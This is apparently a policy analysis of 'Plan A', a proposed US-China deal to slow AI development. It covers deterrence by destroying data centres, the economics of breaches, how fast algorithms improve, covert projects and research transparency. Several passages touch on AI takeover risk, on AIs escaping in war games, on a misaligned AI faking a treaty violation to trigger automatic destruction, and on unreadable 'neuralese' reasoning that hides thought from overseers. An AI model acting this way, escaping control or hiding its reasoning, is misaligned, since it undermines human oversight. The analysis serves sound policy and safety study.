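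Even with accurate logs, governments could disagree about what was happening. A critic of the AI Futures Project's proposal contrasted this with nuclear weapons, where radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other can detect one. The critic likened a government that suspects an intelligence explosion to one that had replaced its radar with a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, who had to reach a consensus that missiles might be on their way.

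Critics have raised a similar problem with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the strategy of sabotaging a rival's AI projects. According to the online reference Longterm Wiki, critics at MIRI and at the research organisations RAND and IAPS objected that MAIM's red lines were unclear and that sabotage could escalate. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls MACD a version of MAIM, and these objections apply to it too. Plan A's inspectors and logs would make a rival's work much easier to see, but the two governments would still not have agreed on when research would justify destroying data centres.

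### Destroying the chips in time

A cheater could prepare before anyone noticed. Davidson describes one that secretly disables the locks in its chips, then disrupts the rival's military operations and flies in troops to hold its data centres. Plan A's two methods of destruction offer some protection, since the cheater would have to defeat both the locks and the rival's soldiers. But a government planning a breach would prepare to defeat both, so the second method is a weaker backup than it would be against an accidental failure.

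A third power makes destruction harder. If Europe caught up, the United States would depend on China to destroy some of Europe's chips, and Davidson warns that China and Europe could jointly start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop. If the United States destroyed half of Europe's compute and China did nothing, Europe's explosion would be only about 1.6 times slower, based on Davidson's rule that ten times the compute makes an explosion five times faster.

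The governments could build chips that need messages from several countries to run, so that any one of those countries could shut them down. But each additional country could also shut them down for a bad reason. Kokotajlo would give this ability to the major powers but not to North Korea, which leaves open what to do about the many countries in between. García Herrero (2026) observed in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that Europe and the rest of the world were not part of the American and Chinese conversation about AI in September.

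The host countries could also block enforcement during a crisis. American troops would have to enter Canada, an ally, to reach the Chinese data centres there, and Chinese troops would have to enter Mongolia. If a host refused, the government enforcing the deal would have to invade it or lose time negotiating. A host could agree in advance to let the troops in, but its government might change. Finding hosts may be easier than persuading them to admit troops later. García Herrero cites a poll in which roughly two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres, so American voters might not mind new ones being built abroad.

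### The choice after a breach

Suppose the United States cheats and China finds out. China could destroy the American data centres, but the United States would then probably destroy China's, because it would gain nothing by leaving a rival's chips running after losing its own. China could instead join the race, and both countries would keep their chips.

Destruction is the better choice for China if the expected harm it avoids is greater than its economic loss:

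p × (r − d) × H > L

Here p is the chance that the alarm is genuine. Given a genuine alarm, r is the chance of catastrophe if China races, and d is the chance if China triggers destruction. H is the harm a catastrophe would do to China and L is China's economic loss from destruction, both measured in years of national output. The value of d is above zero because the cheater may have saved its best models and may rebuild.

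Suppose, as an invented example, that a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 50 years of output and that racing carries a 40% chance of one. If destroying the chips cuts that chance to 20%, it avoids an expected loss of 10 years of output when the alarm is genuine. China should then act if it puts the probability of a breach above L/10. If the cheater has already moved its best models to safety, destruction might cut the risk only to 30%, which would double the threshold to L/5.

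| What China would lose | Loss, in years of output | Certainty needed if the risk falls to 20% | Certainty needed if the risk falls to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, early in the deal | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Data centres and chip factories | 3 | 30% | 60% |
| Data centres, factories and robots, late in the deal | 6 | 60% | Even certainty is not enough |

The loss grows because the two sides would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in special zones where the rival can easily destroy them. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat in full would wreck most of the physical economy. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes Plan A's 2032 caps for the United States of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. The reviewer was unsure whether bombing the robots or having them destroy themselves would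 work reliably, but thought rebuilt factories would pose little danger at first.

In the example, a 10% suspicion of cheating would justify destroying the data centres early in the deal, so a false alarm could end it. Later, China might be certain that the United States had cheated and still prefer to race. The result also depends heavily on how much the leaders fear AI. If they thought a catastrophe was as bad as losing 500 years of output, even the largest loss in the table would be worth accepting if they were 6 or 12% sure of cheating.

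Davidson thinks MACD can last only while both governments remain strongly convinced that a fast explosion could end in AI takeover. Presidents change, and public support for a slowdown may fade. The economic losses would be certain and immediate, and the companies facing them would lobby hard. He cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against American export controls as a small early example, although Washington has since tightened some of them.

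In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo described how the threat might fail without any secret cheating. After several years, a new American president who strongly favours AI takes office. Alignment research has made real progress, and American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are not convinced, but they think a disaster is unlikely and do not want to destroy their economies to prevent one. The United States goes ahead because it expects them not to carry out the threat.

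Kokotajlo considers even this a massive improvement on the present situation, because people would have had several years to study the problem and governments would have intervened if the risk had looked high enough. The second reason weakens as the economy comes to depend on AI. In the example above, a government certain of a breach would destroy the chips early in the deal to avoid an extra 2-percentage-point risk of catastrophe. Late in the deal, it would tolerate any extra risk below 12 points. A government might judge its own interests correctly and still let something very dangerous go ahead.

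The AI Futures Project's war games give some evidence that governments would accept heavy losses. In a fair number of them, the players representing the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, often after an incident such as an AI escaping, but by then it was usually too late. Real leaders would probably be slower to agree, because players lose nothing by shutting down a simulated economy.

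### Why the nuclear comparison is misleading

Under nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would strike back. Fear of losing everything prevents the first strike, the act both sides want to prevent.

Under MACD, both sides want to prevent an intelligence explosion, and the punishment for starting one is an attack on the cheater's data centres. Fear of retaliation therefore discourages the other government from carrying out the punishment. Davidson points out that the closest equivalent to nuclear peace would be for neither country ever to destroy the other's data centres, whatever was happening inside them. That would defeat the purpose of MACD.

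A potential cheater would try to predict the response. Let s be the chance that the rival triggers destruction, G the cheater's gain if it doesn't, and L the cheater's loss if it does. Cheating does not pay if:

s > G / (G + L)

If the gain from cheating is worth 4 years of output and the loss from destruction is 1 year, deterring cheating requires the rival to be more than 80% likely to act. If the loss is 6 years, the threshold falls to 40%. Kokotajlo is therefore partly right to want destruction to cause a large loss, since that discourages cheating even when the threat is less certain. But a larger loss also makes the rival less likely to act, and the size of the loss doesn't matter if a potential cheater expects no response.

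The American promise to defend Western Europe during the Cold War is a closer comparison. To keep it, the United States would have had to risk its own cities over an attack on its allies. It made the promise more believable by stationing troops in Europe, where an invasion would have killed Americans from the start. MACD has no obvious equivalent, because a secret intelligence explosion might harm nobody until it was nearly over.

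Friedman adds that nuclear peace depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, so neither side has to fire in a hurry. Plan A deliberately makes the data centres easy to attack. In a crisis, each government might decide to move first because it feared the other was about to seize or wreck its data centres. Cold storage reduces this pressure by guaranteeing both countries a reserve, but by 2040 the reserve would be tiny compared with what they could lose.

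### Making the threat believable

One of Plan A's authors argues that putting the data centres where their owner can't defend them makes it easier to destroy the chips, because the staff would wreck them before the rival's troops arrived. This would probably lower the chance of a wider war. But China would still lose its own data centres in Canada, so it would have the same reason to hesitate. The staff would also have to act without waiting for a rescue or a last-minute settlement. If they were slow, China could capture the chips intact, and that possibility might encourage an attack even if nobody had cheated.

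Cold storage is meant to make destruction acceptable by restoring the balance that existed before the deal, when the United States had ten times as much compute as China. The United States could therefore punish Chinese cheating and regain its lead, while China could punish American cheating only by wrecking its own economy and falling much further behind. This makes the American threat more believable than the Chinese one, so MACD would restrain China more than the United States.

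An American government might even want to trigger destruction without a serious breach, just to regain its lead. The critic who compared MACD with missile radar similarly worried that Beijing would not want its economy to depend on the judgement of an unstable American president.

The locks in the chips offer a less drastic first step. If China stopped sending its "continue" messages, the American chips would stop working but remain intact. The United States would probably respond by stopping China's chips. Even if the whole economy halted for a week, it would lose only about a fiftieth of a year's output, far less than the losses in the table. The two governments could use the week to investigate, then restart the chips if the alarm was false. A threat to stop chips is therefore much easier to believe than a threat to destroy them, as long as the cheater has not found a way around the locks.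 But governments might also be tempted to use short stoppages in trade disputes, which Kokotajlo hoped the heavy losses from destruction would prevent.

Davidson suggests that as the stock of chips grows, governments should hand the decision to bomb data centres over to highly reliable AI systems. These systems would attack if they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval, so a cheater could no longer hope that a president would lose the nerve to order a strike. If deterrence is the only concern, this is the best solution to that problem.

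It is also very dangerous. Suppose the system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,650 ≈ 31%

To keep that chance below 1%, the daily rate would have to be under about 1 in 360,000, and engineers could not measure such a low rate by watching the system for a few years. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a mistake. An automatic trigger would have no officer to catch such a mistake. A hacker or a misaligned AI that could fake a violation could use the trigger to wreck both economies. The governments would also have to trust an AI with this power while they were slowing AI development because they did not yet know how to make AI trustworthy.

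An automatic trigger would also conflict with the agreement that Treasury Secretary Bessent says Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. An automatic lock that stopped the chips for a few days, while people decided what to do next, would be easier to accept and would do much less harm if it was triggered by mistake.

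### What China would gain, and what it would accept

Davidson's other big worry is that Plan A would help China catch up. China would go from a tenth of America's compute to more than half, and its companies would get every published algorithm. If the deal then broke down and nobody destroyed the chips, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. If both sides did destroy them, China would lose most of its compute but keep its knowledge of algorithms and, most likely, of advanced chipmaking. Davidson thinks China's industrial strength could make it dominant in either case, and fears this would lead to a single global dictator. He does not consider the objection decisive, because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases this one.

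Kokotajlo replies that the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout the deal. He also thinks that publishing algorithms would give away less than it seems, because he assumes that Chinese intelligence services have already penetrated the American companies. If he is right, China would mainly gain time to build chips, and a freeze on chips would remove most of that advantage.

Friedman sees a bargaining problem that better monitoring can't solve. A deal that gave China access to algorithms and time to catch up would appeal to Beijing, but Washington is unlikely to accept one. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Chinese leaders might also fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a shared system that exposed their research and limited their military.

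*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, October 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development and offer to give up the throttling in exchange for a deal that slows both countries. China would then compare the deal with a future in which the United States actively held it back.

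Plan A partly meets Salib's condition. The two governments would raise the capability ceiling together, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that a country losing the race should welcome an enforced tie. But if the deal failed, the chips in cold storage would return China to a tenth of America's compute, so a Chinese leader might see the reserves as making second place permanent. Equal reserves would remove that objection and make China's threat to destroy American chips more believable, but the United States would lose its lead if the deal failed.

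Throttling could also make the deal harder to verify. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that American export controls have encouraged chip smuggling, so even the Chinese government might not know where all of China's chips are. Beijing could then sincerely want a deal but be unable to prove that it was complying. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

Some American hawks expect China to sign readily, but in bad faith. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that Beijing favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. Kokotajlo does not expect China to sign readily for now, because he thinks its leaders do not take loss of control very seriously and believe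 that time is on their side. The critic of Plan A puts the American lead at about eight months and doubts that China would feel it needed rescuing, since it is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production.

Events in 2026 fit Kokotajlo's account better. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and García Herrero concluded from that month's summit that neither government intended to slow down. Prescott (2026) blamed Washington, Beijing and the AI industry for choosing ceremony over action in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*. The summit would have been a good opportunity for China to ask for a treaty if it had wanted one in order to cheat.

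### The estimate that half of deals fail

One of Plan A's authors estimated that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Friedman puts the figure at roughly 48%. A colleague on the project considers this a bigger danger than secret projects, which he thinks have about a 20% chance of overtaking the deal or being on course to do so.

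Kokotajlo ranks a breakdown of the deal as the second most likely way for Plan A to fail, after regulators mistakenly approving something dangerous. Governments might disagree about which research was too risky. They might also go to war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, stop sharing information about their data centres, and then start racing because neither could see what the other was doing.

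The arms control agreements that Astral Codex Ten cites as precedents give another reason to expect trouble. If the START treaties lasted about 28 years before Russia suspended its participation, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted two, that is two failures in 30 years, or one every 15 years. At that steady rate, the chance of failure within t years is:

1 − e^(−t/15)

For ten years, this gives 49%. It matches the paper's estimate partly by luck, because two agreements that failed are not a fair sample. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although North Korea left it. Also, none of these treaties required governments to put a large part of their economies within a rival's reach.

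The rate might also change over time. *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that the deal could become more stable once lie detection works well on people, since leaders who refused a test would look guilty. The reviewer thinks there is about a 70% chance that reliable lie detection will arrive in time. But each new president could decide to leave the deal. Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations, fixed withdrawal periods and domestic laws that can survive a change of government. A withdrawal period would be especially useful if it required a government to switch off its new chips before leaving.

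Plan A can be worth signing even if half of all deals fail. The hypothetical optimist from the argument about freezing chips puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% with no deal, 5% if Plan A works and 50% if it fails and the chips survive. If destroying the chips after a breakdown returns the risk to 10%, Plan A at this failure rate lowers the optimist's overall risk only if governments destroy the chips in more than seven out of eight breakdowns. The pessimist, who puts the three risks at 70%, 15% and 90%, would sign even if nobody ever destroyed a chip, because the overall risk would still fall from 70% to about 53%.

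## How much do published algorithms help a secret project?

A slowdown can also fail while the deal appears to be working, if a government secretly trains a dangerous AI on hidden chips. The AI Futures Project judges that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute (its median estimate). It expects a similar figure for an American project but has studied that case less closely. One of Plan A's authors judges that these projects have about a 20% chance of overtaking the deal or being on course to do so.

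Under Total Research Transparency, a covert project would get nearly every method that legal researchers discover. It would still be short of chips, so those methods would help only to the extent that better algorithms can make up for missing hardware.

### A lag in knowledge and a lag in chips

Suppose a legal company has 10% of world compute and a covert project has 0.5%. The company has 20 times as much. If both use the same algorithms, the covert project can match the company's current models once those algorithms become 20 times as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the number of years this takes is:

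log 20 / log g

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the covert project needs about 2.7 years to match what the company can do today. The company will also have advanced by then, so the project stays about 2.7 years behind as long as the ratio between their chip supplies and the pace of progress don't change.

If the company kept its methods secret and the covert project needed a year to steal or rediscover each one, the project would be 3.7 years behind. Publication would reduce the delay to 2.7 years but wouldn't give the project more chips. If the company's compute then grew a hundredfold while the hidden stock stayed the same, the company would have 2,000 times as much compute as the project, which would need 6.9 years of algorithmic progress to make up the difference. This is the AI Futures Project's reason for combining publication with hardware scaling.

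The calculation leaves out some of the help a covert project would get from publication. AI companies use a lot of compute on experiments, many of which fail, and a project that could read the results would not have to repeat them. If experiments would otherwise have used three-quarters of its compute (an invented figure), publication would give it four times as much for its main training run. At the threefold pace, that equals another 1.3 years of algorithmic progress.

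Plan A would also let any member of the public buy time in the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models. A government could send its researchers there posing as an ordinary company, test ideas on legal chips and save its hidden chips for training. The public logs would record those experiments, but each one might look harmless.

### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 Epoch AI study by Ho and several colleagues. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, for a total gain of roughly 22,000-fold. Even so, growth in compute contributed more to progress than better methods did.

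The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year on updated data. The statistical model also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this assumption could badly bias the result and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho's guess has since gone up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the pace at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This estimate covers both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, the later stages in which it practises tasks and learns to follow instructions.

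A covert project would mostly repeat what other developers had already done, which can be faster than doing it first. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

Projects behind the leaders can save compute through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. Plan A would keep leading models available to ordinary customers, so a covert project could collect the models' outputs even if companies kept their algorithms secret. Distillation is much less useful for overtaking the teacher, because someone has to train a stronger model first.

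A recent example of how much compute better algorithms can save comes from Magic, an AI coding company. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* describes a model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the operations. The run cost around $500,000 and used roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations, about half as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. MIRI's draft treaty would leave up to 16 H100s uninspected, and at the speed the treaty assumes, they could do that many operations in about four months. The comparison covers pretraining only, so a covert group would still have to turn the result into a useful agent.

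Other researchers get much lower numbers by counting only the learning algorithm. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly estimates that core learning algorithms have contributed probably less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes the transformer and one correction to how developers balanced model size against data.

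Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning the software to the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. Byrnes chose these guesses so that they multiply to 600, but they show how a large fall in cost can include only a modest gain from algorithms.

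The table applies the earlier formula to these estimates. The last column uses the 200-fold gap between all legal AI research and the covert project in Plan A's scenario.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Years to make up for 20 times fewer chips | Years to make up for 200 times fewer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19-fold | Plan A, if 90% of progress comes from compute | 17 | 30 |
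| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, with fixed data and model size | 6.4 | 11 |
| 3-fold | Ho, pretraining from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, including post-training | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low estimate for catching up | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high estimate for catching up | 0.7 | 1.3 |

A covert project that could use only published papers would be closer to the 1.6-fold row. One that could also get good data and train on the answers of legal models (distillation) would be closer to the bottom of the table. Plan A would keep some large datasets secret, which helps, but it can't easily prevent distillation while the public has access to the models.

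Publication also becomes more dangerous as legal research speeds up. The earlier leakage estimates were 67% for full publication and 14% for confined researchers. At those rates, if legal research improved algorithms threefold a year for nine years, a covert project would gain about 750-fold with publication and fourfold with confinement. If regulators held progress to 19% a year over the same period, it would gain about 2.9-fold with publication and 1.2-fold with confinement.

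### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Most of these estimates rely on outsiders' guesses about how much compute companies used. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released internal measurements of its progress in pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use the same measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

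The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A model reads a text it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, the loss over N pieces is:

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Better predictions lower the loss, so researchers can use the loss to track progress even after a model has solved the usual tests.

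OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

This does not show that OpenAI's algorithms improved seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute, and the steeper line covers less than a year. A LessWrong user offered an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and could then have used the chips it had accumulated in the meantime for several larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as the result of two years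 of research arriving at once. The user does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks that gains in compute efficiency from software, rather than extra chips, are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

The disagreement matters for covert projects because they could copy OpenAI's methods if the company had to publish them, but not its chips. To work out how much of the fall in loss came from better algorithms and how much from more compute, outsiders would need to know how much compute went into each of the 13 models. A company can disclose a model's compute and loss without revealing its algorithms, so governments could measure the pace of progress even under a deal that kept methods secret.

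Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and noted that it excludes reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise tasks such as coding and receive rewards. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this gap in November 2026. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast (95% interval 35 to 75%) as those of the best open-weight models.

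If the same holds for a covert project, a chip shortage that kept it from pretraining better models would only roughly halve its progress, as long as it could keep copying the newest post-training methods. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Post-training also needs compute, so a project with few chips might not be able to copy all of these methods.

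### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurements of how an algorithm's value depends on scale. Forethought used this MIT study, which covers the move from LSTMs to transformers, to argue that larger runs reveal new methods.

The team trained small language models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They removed modern improvements one at a time and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The combined gain from all the improvements was smaller than the product of the individual gains, because some overlapped.

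The team then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with compute. Most did not, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. By the figures that Epoch AI quotes, it was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. A straight line through those two points, on a graph where each step is a factor of ten, gives an advantage at C operations of:

26 × (C / (3 × 10¹⁶))^0.42

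Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6. At 10²³ operations, the formula gives an advantage of about 14,000-fold. Epoch AI's own extrapolation from the full set of results gives more than 20,000-fold.

Nobody has measured an advantage nearly that large. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers about six orders of magnitude. The formula would give about 3,000-fold if the exponent were a quarter lower and about 70,000-fold if it were a quarter higher. In the current version of the study, Gundlach and colleagues report slightly different measurements, 7.9-fold and 29-fold, and a total gain of about 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which was typical of notable models in 2023. They attribute 88% of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and data.

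The team also did not test better data, reinforcement learning or designs that activate only part of a model at a time. They warn that someone might find better settings for the LSTM, which would shrink the transformer's lead.

If the pattern is real, most of the 22,000-fold gain was never available to people with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithmic progress over about a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from hardware over ten years. A university group or a criminal gang that copied every published method would benefit much less than a leading company does.

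A government's covert project would be large enough to use the pretraining methods that worked in the largest training runs of 2025. The one in Plan A's scenario has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. At the speed MIRI's draft treaty assumes, those chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, which is at most about eight times as many as the largest 2025 runs used. Even at a quarter of that speed, the project could match those runs.

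The covert project's small scale would be a greater handicap in using methods discovered later in Plan A, when legal training runs reach 10³² operations. If a new method's advantage grew with compute as quickly as the transformer's did, and it was worth 1,000-fold in the largest legal run, it would be worth about 15-fold to the covert project. That is still a large gain, and the project would probably never have found the method by itself. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some such methods might even make small models worse. The covert project could learn from published work which ones were worth trying.

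### A new kind of AI on ordinary hardware

All of these calculations assume that advanced AI will continue to need a lot of compute. Byrnes expects that to change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent and that researchers will eventually replace them with a very different kind of AI that works more like the brain. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a version with human-level ability and speed. Training it would take a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022.

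Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough for the genome to encode, yet it lets people learn farming, science and computing, which had nothing to do with life on the African savannah. Nobody knows how the brain's learning algorithm works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful algorithm remains undiscovered. He thinks researchers who test small models and publish their results are most likely to find it.

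He also guesses that once the new approach does anything impressive, researchers would need only 0 to 30 more person-years to reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, assumed millions of person-years for a similar jump.

If Byrnes is right, the lag in chips would hardly matter. Tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, and he thinks knowing what happens inside every giant data centre would help only marginally. A covert project with 500,000 H100s could run at least 500,000 human-level AIs. Plan A concedes that a new paradigm would reach any covert projects immediately and that nobody could undo this. Its rules for large training runs would do little to stop somebody who needed only one graphics card.

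The usual reply, which Byrnes associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake. He offers a few possible exceptions, including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. People overlooked the simple idea of suitcase wheels for decades, but companies were not spending billions of dollars a year looking for it. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* also argued at length for a slower takeoff.

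The transformer is the closest AI precedent for the breakthrough Byrnes predicts, but it was much less abrupt. Gundlach and colleagues currently estimate that it improved compute efficiency about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and its advantage grew as developers bought more chips. Byrnes expects a far larger gain from a breakthrough that would work on almost no compute from the start.

Byrnes draws a different lesson from the same history. If ordinary improvements to language models have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, developers must have got close to the best possible transformer soon after its invention. Developers of a new kind of AI might then also get close to its limit within months. If algorithms improve slowly between breakthroughs, a covert project would gain less from most published papers, but the rare important paper would be more dangerous.

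Rules on compute could also affect what researchers work on. A LessWrong user who supports limits on data centres worried that the limits might push AI companies to look for alternatives to language models while the companies still had plenty of money and staff. In that user's view, scaling up hardware at least keeps companies busy with the kind of AI they already understand. Others replied that almost any alternative would also benefit from large numbers of chips, so limits would slow the search too. One participant expected companies to assign thousands of AI researchers to foundational problems, in which case more compute would make a new paradigm easier to find.

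### Evidence that could settle the question

Small experiments would provide the most useful evidence. If Byrnes is right, a new learning algorithm should at some point do something on a single graphics card that language models need thousands of times as much compute to do. If future breakthroughs are more like the transformer, their gains should be modest in small runs and increase as the runs grow. Researchers could test how common that pattern is by repeating the MIT experiments at 10²⁰ operations or more and extending them to cover data and reinforcement learning.

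Byrnes also argues that superintelligence will require a new paradigm. He expects that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If they did, he would be wrong about needing a new paradigm, though a far more efficient one could still exist.

A long period without a breakthrough would be weaker evidence. It should lower confidence in Byrnes's view somewhat, especially if companies had put serious effort into brain-like designs, but past progress can't rule out an undiscovered algorithm. Governments might therefore have to decide whether to publish everything without knowing which view is right. Under Total Research Transparency, regulators would at least see a suspicious small-scale result immediately, but so would a covert project.

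## Does publishing algorithms reduce investment in finding them?

Plan A describes publication as a second line of defence behind direct regulation of algorithmic progress, arguing that it would weaken companies' incentive to look for new methods. Whether it would work depends largely on how much a company can still earn from a discovery once its competitors can read it.

### What companies would publish

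Total Research Transparency applies to research data centres, where companies run experiments and train models. Other data centres would serve approved models to customers, and most ordinary conversations there could stay private.

Each research data centre would keep two internal databases, one closed and one open. The closed database would hold the model weights, most of the training data and some of the settings researchers choose before a training run. Nobody, including the company's own staff, could read it directly. The open database would hold everything else, including the code, the instructions given to AIs and the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from it, or have an AI search it and write a short report on a particular line of research.

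The limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data, which protects the weights, would still leave plenty of room for code and research notes. Users would bid for a share of that capacity, and everything they took out would be copied to a free public database. A company could therefore pay to see a rival's work sooner, but it could not buy exclusive access.

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, pointed out on Reserve's investment podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* that publishing training code while keeping the weights private is close to the opposite of what "open source" AI usually means. Companies that call a model open typically release the weights and may keep the training code private. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* gives two reasons for doing the reverse. Outsiders can check training code for hidden aims more easily than they can check a model's billions of weights. Released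 weights are also easier to abuse than public code, because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less compute than training a new one.

All this would be a big change. In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR described trying to assess the leading companies' risks in 2026. The evaluators had to show in advance how each question related to misalignment, and company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could see all the information. A friend of the evaluator compared the work to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

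### The neuralese example

Plan A's transparency proposal uses neuralese, model reasoning that humans can't read, as an example of how publication would change a company's decisions. Without publication, even companies that value readable reasoning have a reason to look for a more efficient alternative, because a competitor might find one first and keep it secret.

If all research were public, a company would see immediately if a competitor made a serious attempt at neuralese, so it would not need its own neuralese programme as insurance. If it started one anyway and succeeded, it would give up readable reasoning for an advantage that every competitor could copy. If only government auditors could see the research, the company could still hope to profit from the method, so it would also have a reason to persuade the auditors that neuralese was less dangerous than it sounded.

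The example is plausible, but companies have shown some restraint without publication. The METR evaluator reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they did not use neuralese designs. The companies may be avoiding these designs for safety, or the designs may not work well enough yet. Their answers also don't rule out that they are researching neuralese for later use.

### What a lead is worth

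The argument that markets underfund research because its results are public goods goes back to Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). Nelson focused on basic research, which is often useful in industries far from the one that funded it. Arrow noted that even a secret idea is hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its value without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay.

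Appropriability is the share of a discovery's value that its discoverer can keep. Economists usually treat low appropriability as a problem for governments to solve with patents or public funding, but Plan A favors it for AI algorithms.

Suppose a discovery costs C = $100 million and earns a company R = $1 billion a year for as long as no competitor has it. If the company's lead lasts L years, its profit is:

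R × L − C

A one-year lead earns $1 billion, ten times the cost. A one-month lead earns about $83 million, so the company loses $17 million. It breaks even with a lead of about five weeks.

Most research projects could also fail. If a project succeeds with probability p, the company should fund it only if p × R × L is greater than C. The table shows the minimum p for leads of different lengths.

| Lead over competitors | Earnings during the lead | Chance of success needed to break even |
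|---|---|---|
| One year | $1 billion | 10% |
| Six months | $500 million | 20% |
| Three months | $250 million | 40% |
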